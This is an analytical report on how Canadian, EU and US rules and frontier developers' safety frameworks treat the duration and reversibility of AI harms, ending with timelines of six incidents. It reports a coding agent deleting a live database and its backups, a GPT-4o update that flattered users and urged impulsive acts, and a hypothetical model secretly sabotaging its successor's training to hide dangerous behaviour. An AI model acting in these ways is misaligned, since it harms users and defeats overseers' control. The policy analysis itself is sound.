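| Level | Impacts in the 2023 text | Impacts in the 2024 draft |
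|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Little to no, easily reversible and brief |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | High, difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

At every level, the draft also added the system's operating context and the sensitivity of its data as considerations. According to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the aim was to make the descriptions match what departments assess.

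The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's public guidance has changed in the same direction. In 2024, its page on the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still said that reversibility and expected duration distinguish the levels. The May 2026 version says that levels "also vary" with duration and reversibility, and lists context and data risk beside them.

In both sets of descriptions, larger impacts last longer and are harder to reverse, so some harms fit no level. Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses a woman a visa, and she misses her father's funeral. An official can issue the visa a week later, so that part of the harm is brief and reversible, but missing the funeral is irreversible.

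The boundary between Levels II and III matters most for human supervision. Under the 2023 text, a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must step in at specific points and make the final decision. The 2024 draft keeps this rule and adds that people must review the system's output and be able to override it.

The 2023 text also required recovery plans at the top two levels in case the system became unavailable. These plans did not have to cover a client's recovery from a wrong decision. The Secretariat proposed removing the requirement because other security policies already covered it.

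### How little the time questions count

Departments do not choose a level by comparing their system with the descriptions. They fill in a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage they score determines the level:

| Share of the 169 points | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

Twenty of the questions, worth up to 52 points, are about impact. The 16 questions about data are worth slightly more, at 55 points.

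Only two of the impact questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool are directly about reversibility and duration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the possible answers. A department can call the impacts of a decision reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. For duration, it can say that the impacts are likely to be brief, that some may last months and a few longer, that they can last years, or that most are perpetual. The duration options mention months and years but give no cut-offs, and they don't define "brief".

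The 2025 wording makes the duration question more cautious. Departments now have to say how long impacts "could" last, rather than how long they "will" last. This is closer to the worst credible outcome that chemical safety assessors use.

In assessments that departments published under earlier versions, "reversible" and "brief" scored one point each, while "likely reversible" and "a matter of months" scored two each. If the remaining answers continue the pattern, "irreversible" and "perpetual" would score four each, and the two questions would make up eight of the 169 points, or just under 5 percent.

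The best and worst pairs of answers would differ by only six points, while each level is about 42 points wide. Changing "reversible" and "brief" to "irreversible" and "perpetual" would therefore raise a system's level only if its score was already within six points of the next level. In the published assessments, a system received four points for using personal information and another four for connecting to other IT systems, which together exceed the six-point difference between a brief, reversible harm and a perpetual, irreversible one.

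The weights are a matter of judgement. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat assigns points to each question based on its significance relative to the others.

The rule for uncertain answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that does not know how long a wrong decision would affect people would therefore record the impact as brief. The chemical industry's Environmental Harm Index instead rounds recovery times up. Since recovery times are often unknown before a system launches, the Canadian rule is likely to make harms look shorter than they are.

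### How good practice can remove the human decision

A department can lower its risk score by answering 41 further questions about how it manages risk. The answers are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80 percent of those points, or 62, can deduct 15 percent from its risk score.

Suppose a system that decides benefit claims scores 90 risk points. That is 53 percent of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and an official must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 points for managing risk, the score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45 percent. The system is now at Level II and may decide claims without direct human involvement. The deduction moves any system that scores between about 86 and 99 risk points from Level III to Level II.

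Some of the measures that earn the deduction could speed up recovery. An appeals process helps people get wrong decisions corrected, and a record of every decision helps the department find others with the same error. But a department can also earn points for consulting colleagues or completing a privacy assessment, which may not shorten a harm, and it doesn't have to show that people would recover faster.

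The deduction in this example is 13.5 points, more than twice the likely difference between the best and worst answers about time. Even if the 90 points included the highest scores for irreversible and perpetual impacts, the system would still drop to Level II. A department could therefore let software make decisions with permanent effects because it had managed other risks well.

The Canadian method combines consequences and safeguards in one score. The British chemical guideline avoids this by setting the tier of an accident before it counts any safeguards. The Canadian method does reward departments for good practice, and its 15 percent limit stops safeguards from cancelling out a very high risk score.

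One possible fix is to place any system whose impacts are irreversible or perpetual at Level III or above, whatever its total score. The rule would need a minimum impact size, because otherwise a system that made small but permanent errors would need a human to approve every decision. Departments assess their own systems, so some might rate irreversible impacts as "difficult to reverse" to avoid the rule.

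### The answers departments gave

Four published assessments show how departments have applied the time questions:

| System | Reversibility | Duration | Points for both | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work permit triage | Reversible | Some impacts last months, a few longer | 3 | II |
| Pay backlog assistant | Likely reversible | Brief | 3 | II |
| Employment insurance backlog | Reversible | Brief | 2 | II |
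| Employment insurance workload | Reversible | Brief | 2 | I |

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses rule-based tools to sort work permit applications and confirm eligibility in routine cases. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) states that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply, can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, and often succeed later. It adds that the tools cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so they do not cause negative impacts themselves.

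That last point is a good reason for a low score. The right to reapply is a weaker reason, because it shows that a remedy exists but not how long it takes. The 90 days are a deadline for the applicant, not a recovery time. For example, someone who gets a permit on the second attempt may already have lost the job it was for.

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) assessed an AI assistant that helps staff resolve public servants' pay problems. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes the impacts as brief because staff can check the assistant's analysis and amend an incorrect transaction. But PSPC designed the assistant for a backlog of cases more than 365 days old. If a new error joined that queue, an employee could wait over a year for a correction that staff could enter quickly. The assessment seems to describe how easily staff can correct an error, not when the employee would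 receive the money.

PSPC also qualified for the 15 percent deduction, which reduced its score from 54 to 46 but left the system at Level II. IRCC scored 52 but earned too few points for managing risk to get the deduction.

The third system predicts whether recalculating an old employment insurance claim would change the payment, so officials can close claims where it would not. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* calls the impacts reversible and brief because the claims are no longer active. It estimates that claimants who should have received more would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900.

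Those figures show that the typical loss is small, but not how long it lasts. A claimant whose file is closed by mistake remains underpaid until somebody notices. If nobody does, the loss is permanent, even though the department could have reversed it at any time.

Employment and Social Development Canada gave the same two answers for a later model that does similar work. The department explained them by describing how the model would ease officials' workload, without mentioning reversibility or duration. Elsewhere in the assessment, it describes random checks on claims that the model predicts will not change, and says that officials will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. Those safeguards would have been much better evidence for its answers.

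The later model scored 30 points and was placed at Level I, while the earlier one scored 27 and was placed at Level II. This is probably because the Secretariat had added questions in between, which raised the maximum score and made 30 points a smaller share of it. Under the rules at the time, the department had to arrange an expert review and notify clients for the Level II system but not for the Level I system. The answers about time were identical, so they did not cause the change.

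These four assessments show that a department can publish an answer about duration without estimating a recovery time, but they are too few to show how departments usually answer.

The 2024 draft would allow better estimates by requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where people overrode the system. If a department also recorded when each wrong decision took effect and when the client recovered, it could report the median and longest recovery times at its next scheduled review. Its later assessments could then use this evidence, though its first would still be a forecast.

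### Reversibility in the EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places strict duties on AI systems in listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to the list. A new use must fall within an area already on the list, such as education or employment, and must threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there.

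Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must weigh 11 criteria when it judges the threat an AI system poses. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcomes with the available technical means. The Act does not count outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

This exception rules out some of the reasoning in the Canadian assessments. If a system's wrong refusals violated applicants' fundamental rights, the Commission could not call those harms easily reversible merely because applicants can try again. But the exception also means that the criterion distinguishes few cases. Every use that qualifies for the list threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so the most important harms are all "not easily reversible" by definition. The criterion cannot distinguish a wrongful school exclusion that lasts a week from one that lasts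 three years.

Another of the Act's 11 criteria is whether existing law offers effective redress other than claims for damages. In effect, the Commission must look for ways to correct the outcome rather than rely on compensation alone.

### When a disruption is irreversible

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

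- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the infrastructure category requires the harm to be irreversible. Suppose an AI safety system shuts down a region's water pumps, leaving 200,000 people without running water for 11 days. Under the British drinking-water rule, this would count as 52.8 million person-hours without water, well inside the second-highest severity band. Under a strict reading of the EU definition, it would not be an infrastructure incident, because the supply came back. It would count as a serious incident only if it also had one of the other results, such as serious illness.

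A looser reading that counted the 11 lost days as irreversible would be too broad, because it would cover every disruption. A useful definition has to fall between the two readings, and repair time is an obvious way to set it. For example, a regulator could treat a disruption as irreversible if the operator could not restore normal service within 30 days.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents, and the Commission published a draft for consultation in September 2025. Guidance can clarify a word such as "irreversible" without changing the law, though only courts can give a binding interpretation.

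### Reporting before anyone knows the recovery time

Article 73 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
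| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines limit the time to report an incident, not the time to recover from it. They start when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company that is slow to notice a failure has a later deadline.

The shortest deadline applies to the category that may take longest to confirm. Two days after the water pumps stop, engineers may not know whether they can restart them or must replace them. The Act partly solves this by letting the company file an incomplete report and finish it later. A cautious company could report any serious disruption unless it already knows the disruption is reversible. But a company that expects a quick repair has a reason to wait, and if the repair fails, its report will be late.

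The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these reports and for most duties on the listed high-risk uses. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, so when reporting starts in practice depends on the outcome of that proposal. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and an EU code of practice explains that duty in more detail.

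### The same harm under both sets of rules

Neither Canada's directive nor the AI Act states how many days or years make a harm long-lasting or irreversible. There are good reasons to avoid a single number, since a month without a benefit payment can lead to a family losing its home, while a month's delay to a fishing licence in winter may do no harm. UK financial regulators instead require each firm to set a time limit for each important service. A Canadian department could do the same for each type of decision, and the questionnaire could then measure duration against that limit.

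Without such limits, recovery time makes little difference to how either government would treat the fraud-detection model that wrongly withheld payments from 200 households. Before launch, a Canadian department might have rated the model's impacts "likely reversible" and expected them to last months, for a total of four points. After seeing some households take four years to recover, it would probably choose "difficult to reverse" and "years", which would add two points, or about 1 percent of the maximum score.

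In the EU, the error would be a serious incident if it breached laws protecting fundamental rights, and the provider would normally have 15 days to report it. The deadline would be the same even if every household had recovered by that evening.

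## Recoverability in the risk thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, also set their own risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. These thresholds concern much larger harms than a wrong benefit decision, such as a biological attack or the failure of a national power grid. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define such thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the developers' policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

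### From capability test to safeguard

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. For example, someone with basic scientific training might use the model to make a known biological weapon. The developer then defines the capability that would make this possible, called a capability threshold, and chooses tests for it. Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so the tests use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. If the model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule it out, the developer adds safeguards and checks whether they are strong enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, lists capability thresholds among the elements they share.

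OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of risk it tracks. A model that reaches High generally needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

OpenAI reached this point in August 2026 with a model named Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at that level. The added safeguards include stronger protections against harmful cyber actions and monitoring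 of the model's reasoning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

None of these steps required an estimate of recovery time. Astra met the threshold because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An attacker with that capability might stop a payment network that engineers restart the next day, or wreck transformers that take two years to replace. The threshold and the safeguards would be the same in both cases. Recovery time can affect a threshold mainly at the start, when the developer decides which outcomes are bad enough to guard against.

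### OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable without frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable". To meet the last criterion, people must feel the severe harm immediately, or the harm must be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. If a risk meets the other four criteria, the result is:

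| | A feasible remedy exists | No feasible remedy exists |
|---|---|---|
| **People feel the harm immediately** | Tracked | Tracked |
| **The harm builds up gradually** | Not tracked | Tracked |

The criterion can select harms that are quick to repair over harms that take years. Suppose AI pricing software gradually raises prices across an economy and costs consumers $300 billion over ten years, and courts need another 15 years to refund them. This risk does not meet the criterion because a remedy exists. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage in a day would meet it, even if engineers could repair everything within a week.

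This makes more sense if the purpose is to find harms that leave people no time to react. A developer has to prepare in advance for a one-day attack, whereas a regulator might notice rising prices and step in. But the criterion sets no time limit for a remedy, and a feasible one can take decades.

Zvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only risks that meet all five criteria. OpenAI does study some other capabilities, such as a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, as "research categories" that it may track later. It already tracks AI self-improvement, partly because it considers a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration of AI research "potentially irremediable".

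OpenAI uses a much lower threshold to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which is not a tracked category in the *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers the scale and probability of the harm, but recovery is not a stated factor.

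### Developers that set no damage figure

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no number. For new chemical and biological weapons, the benchmark is consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people and disrupted schools and businesses for years, so an assessor could compare both deaths and duration, or deaths alone.

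Irreversibility appears more clearly in Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that might work against their developer, which covers systems whose sabotage could plausibly make a future global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. "Irreversibly" here describes a change in risk rather than an injury. For example, a model used inside an AI company might secretly alter the training of its successor so that the new model hides dangerous behaviour. Nobody is hurt that day, and the company can retrain the successor if a reviewer finds the change a week later, but the danger remains if nobody notices.

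Anthropic notes that sabotage would generally be irreversible only if it went unnoticed. For this kind of harm, most of the recovery time may pass before anyone detects it.

The safeguard attached to this threshold is less firm than the wording suggests. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to publish reports on its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

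Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks, with thresholds called critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, but the company has left open where severe harm begins. In a 2025 paper on AI safety, its researchers described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and wrote that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a given harm qualifies.

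A company has good reason not to settle such a question alone, but it still has to decide when a model is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers could not judge the argument without a definition of severe harm, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, again with no time element.

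Meta differs by making permanence part of its definition of catastrophe. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, starts from outcomes Meta wants to prevent and works back to the capabilities that could cause them. It describes catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gives no damage figure. Meta also requires an outcome to be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria.

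### Two US state laws and the EU code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

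The words "single incident" limit how duration can count. If AI agents committed separate thefts worth $10 million a month for ten years, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) criticise a similar gap in developers' frameworks, which focus on catastrophic events and leave out long-term effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

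New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that modelled it largely on California's law. Neither version of the threshold uses recovery time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, has no damage figure, but it comes closer to recoverability than the state laws do. It lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of several characteristics that can help make a risk "systemic", its term for risks large enough to need special management. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, also find irreversibility in the code's treatment of loss of control, which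 they describe as when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

The definitions of harm compare as follows:

| Framework or law | Damage figure | Reversibility | Duration of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | None |
| Anthropic | None | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe | None |
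| Google DeepMind | None | None in its researchers' definition of severe harm | None |
| Meta, 2025 framework | None | Potentially irreversible; "instantaneous or irremediable" | None |
| California, SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | None |
| EU code of practice | None | Difficulty of reversal; difficulty of regaining control | None |

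The EU code sets deadlines for reports on serious incidents. A developer must update its report at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office, which receives these reports, could build a record of how long incidents last by comparing the dates of onset and resolution. It would still need to check whether "resolved" meant that the victims had recovered or only that the developer had fixed its model.

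### When a rule waits for confirmed harm

A threshold for reporting an incident has to be triggered while people can still limit the damage. In their April 2026 study, Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53, the EU AI Act and the EU code with incident rules in other industries. They then checked ten documented AI incidents, with variations, against eight proposed criteria for an international response. They found that a rule requiring confirmed harm may trigger only after severe, irreversible harm has spread.

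Suppose, for example, that thieves copy the weights of a model that can find unknown flaws in power-station software. The developer discovers the theft within hours but cannot see what the thieves do next. Four months later, turbines fail at a utility in another country, whose engineers don't know which model the attackers used. Neither the developer nor the utility can connect the theft to the harm. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", and add that developers have the least incentive to report what they see.

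Under California's SB 53, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The law requires a report without confirmed harm only when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

Gomez and colleagues propose that three events should trigger an international response at once, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm:

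- a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed containment
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct a system or shut it down

None of the ten documented incidents was a theft of weights, so the finding is based more on the wording of the rules than on an actual unreported theft. The reasoning is still persuasive, because it depends only on who can see what. It also means that a measured recovery time could never serve as an early trigger, so recovery could influence the response only through a forecast.

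In the study's method, an assessor estimates *D* for each of four layers of recovery. *D* is the share of the earlier state that nobody can restore, from 0 if everything is recoverable to 1 if nothing is. An assessor can judge containment within hours, control within days or weeks, and technical repair within weeks or months, but may need years to judge society's recovery. The first decision therefore uses the highest value of *D* that fits the early reports, and the assessor revises it as evidence arrives. The reasoning is the same as for quasi-option value, since a low grade given too early may permanently close off some responses.

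*D* measures how much of the loss is permanent, not how long the rest takes to recover. A power grid that takes a week to repair fully and one that takes 15 years could both have a *D* of 0. The method also sets *D* to 1 for technical and social recovery whenever nobody can regain control of the system. That seems too coarse for stolen weights, because the utility can replace its turbines even if the thieves keep the weights forever.

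### Two billion-dollar harms in one matrix

An outage that causes more than a billion dollars in losses can be mostly repaired within a week. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that over 97 percent of its Windows sensors, the programs that protect customers' computers, were online again. No AI model caused the outage, but an attack using one could also cause large losses and be followed by a quick recovery.

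Two invented scenarios, both just above California's line, show what a recovery band would change:

- **The theft.** An AI agent acting without human oversight takes $1.1 billion from customers' bank accounts. The banks trace the transfers and return all the money within seven days.
- **The valley.** A model gives terrorists expert help to spread a long-lasting poison over a farming valley. Nobody dies, but farms and homes lose $1.1 billion in value, and nobody can use the land for 40 years.

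Under SB 53, both would count as catastrophic. The five-level severity scale puts both at level 4. The chemical industry's matrix, which raises an accident's level for both severity and slow recovery, could separate them, but it has no bands for money and leaves out most harm that lasts less than a year. This illustrative version adds both:

| Immediate damage | Under 1 year | 1–10 years | 10–20 years | Over 20 years |
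|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | Below A | A | B | C |
| $10–100 billion | A | B | C | D |
| Over $100 billion | B | C | D | D |

The theft falls below level A, and the poisoning of the valley reaches level C. If AI regulators followed the chemical guideline in tolerating harm at each level a tenth as often as harm at the level below, they would tolerate the poisoning a thousandth as often as the theft.

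Some people would reject the other rankings this method produces. It ranks the valley equal to a $150 billion loss that takes five years to repair, and above a $150 billion loss that takes a month to repair. This happens because the method gives a step in duration the same weight as a tenfold increase in damage, and nothing about AI harm justifies that particular weighting.

The three-level gap between the theft and the valley also depends on the assessor counting the banks' repairs, which keep the theft below level A. The chemical rule ignores any clean-up, so under it customers might never get their money back, and the theft would be level C, the same as the valley.

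The money figure may already include time. The price of farmland reflects the income buyers expect from it. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, $48 million a year in lost income over 40 years has a present value of about $1.1 billion. If the assessor reached $1.1 billion this way, the matrix would count the same lost years twice. If the assessor counted only the first year's loss, the harm to the valley would be $48 million, far below California's threshold. A severity–duration matrix for AI would therefore need one rule for counting damage, such as including only losses in the first month, and lower money bands to match.

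### The case for leaving time out

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer measuring harm in deaths and dollars. An investigator can establish that 51 people died, but cannot establish soon after an attack that land will be unusable for 40 years. A company also needs to know whether it has broken the law. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn that people may miss serious incidents if they have to apply untestable definitions under time pressure.

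Forecasts are also weak. Raman and colleagues point out that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a regulator a very broad range instead of a clear line. Chemical safety assessors struggle to predict a river's recovery even with records of past spills, and nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks.

Time to recovery also adds little when grading the most severe cases. If an attack kills thousands of people, most of the harm is permanent even if the buildings are rebuilt, and a death count already measures it.

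When a developer decides whether to release a model, it can only forecast both how many people a future attack might kill and how long recovery would take. For an engineered disease, the death toll could range from a handful to millions. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for this kind of uncertainty, and a regulator could treat recovery time in the same way.

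Regulators can also use broad bands of recovery time instead of exact estimates. An expert who cannot say whether a poisoned valley needs 30 years or 60 to recover can still say that it will take longer than fixing a frozen bank transfer. Broad bands should work reasonably well for money, machines and contaminated land, where people understand how repair happens. They work much less well for public trust or election results. If assessors had to assume the worst whenever they were unsure, they would put most harms to trust or elections in the top band, and the bands would no longer distinguish between them.

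Developers would probably forecast recovery times themselves and would benefit from short forecasts, so the measure would give them one more number they could choose in their own favour. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, already criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

One way to limit this problem is to let recovery time add harms to a threshold but never remove them. California could keep its existing thresholds and add, for example, property damage of more than $100 million that would take over 20 years to repair. The billion-dollar theft would still count, however quickly the banks returned the money, and so would a poisoned valley with less damage. A developer could not avoid the existing thresholds by promising a fast repair, though it might still understate how long damage between $100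 million and $1 billion would take to repair.

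## Six AI incidents timed from damage to repair

Forecasts of recovery time would be easier to check if more people had timed past AI incidents to the end. The table gives the timelines of six incidents, using the same five points for each. The six are hand-picked to show how the measure works on different kinds of harm, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI incidents happen or how long they usually last. A question mark means the table's sources do not give the time.

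| Incident | Damage done | Detected | Contained | Service restored | People back at their baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | 24 April 2026, in nine seconds | Within 10 minutes | ? | Old data within about 30 hours, all data in perhaps 2–3 days | ? |
| Swedish television season | By 14 October 2026 | ? | ? | Planned for 2027 | ? |
| GPT-4o update | From 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Partly on 27 April | About 29 April | ? |
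| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | More than two months later | ? | No known outage | ? |
| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Dutch childcare benefits | From 2013 | 2017–2018 | October 2019 at the earliest | No general outage | Unfinished in 2025 |

The last column shows no completed recoveries. Companies have good reasons to announce that a system works again, but few track their customers until all of them have recovered.

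### Two deletions

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored there, according to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

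Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The deletion was already over, but most of the harm to his customers came later. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

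Railway recovered the customer's data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the customer is "back up with all their data". The post is undated, but he assumes that readers saw the founder's complaint within the past day, so the full technical recovery probably took two to three days. He says that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

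The rental companies' recovery is harder to date. Crane expected the billing problems alone to take weeks to fix, because newer customers were still paying through Stripe, a payments company, but had no account in the restored database. Railway later recovered the missing data, which should have shortened the job, but somebody presumably still had to merge the recovered database with the bookings that customers had entered by hand over the weekend.

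Early descriptions of the incident can easily mislead a grader. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But the founder had written that 30 hours had passed since the deletion, not that the service had been down throughout, and the data later came back.

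A grader might even have called the PocketOS loss irreversible. Eleven days before that deletion, another customer had lost a volume through the same Railway interface. A Railway employee replied in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The PocketOS recovery shows that a supplier's first answer about what it can restore is weak evidence that harm is irreversible.

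The second deletion may not have involved AI. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, from a production company's server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim and puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that point. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4 then investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

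TV4's account is the better supported of the two because it comes from a named official and an investigation. If it is right, the case is not an AI harm under Hoffmann and Frase's definition, which requires a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. The case is still useful for testing the measure, because editors need the same time to replace the episodes regardless of who or what deleted them.

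Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, dates the deletion to five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November. That would be 18 October, four days after the story broke, so the figure must be approximate. The new premiere is due in 2027, at least 40 days late. Recovery will take at least 79 days from the first news report, and longer from the deletion itself, which came earlier.

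The raw footage survived, and TV4's programme director said the main loss was time. The hundreds of lost working days measure labour rather than elapsed time, so a broadcaster can shorten the recovery by hiring more editors, but viewers still miss the November premiere.

### A flattering model and a false tip

OpenAI published a much more precise timeline when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it on Friday. It then monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear.

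Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, as a quick but partial containment. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version again and that paid users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). The technical recovery took about five days from onset, or about two from the day OpenAI recognised the problem.

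Nobody knows how long the users took to recover. Someone who quit a job or broke off a relationship on the model's encouragement did not get it back when OpenAI restored the old version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. A person who really had the disorder might have needed months to recover from a relapse.

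Neowin gives ChatGPT's user base at the time as 500 million. If the update had led one user in a million to make a decision that took a year to repair, 500 people would have had recovery times 73 times as long as the model's. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the real rate would be difficult to establish because some of those people would have made the same decision anyway. OpenAI describes several changes to its testing and launch process but no attempt to find users who had acted on bad advice.

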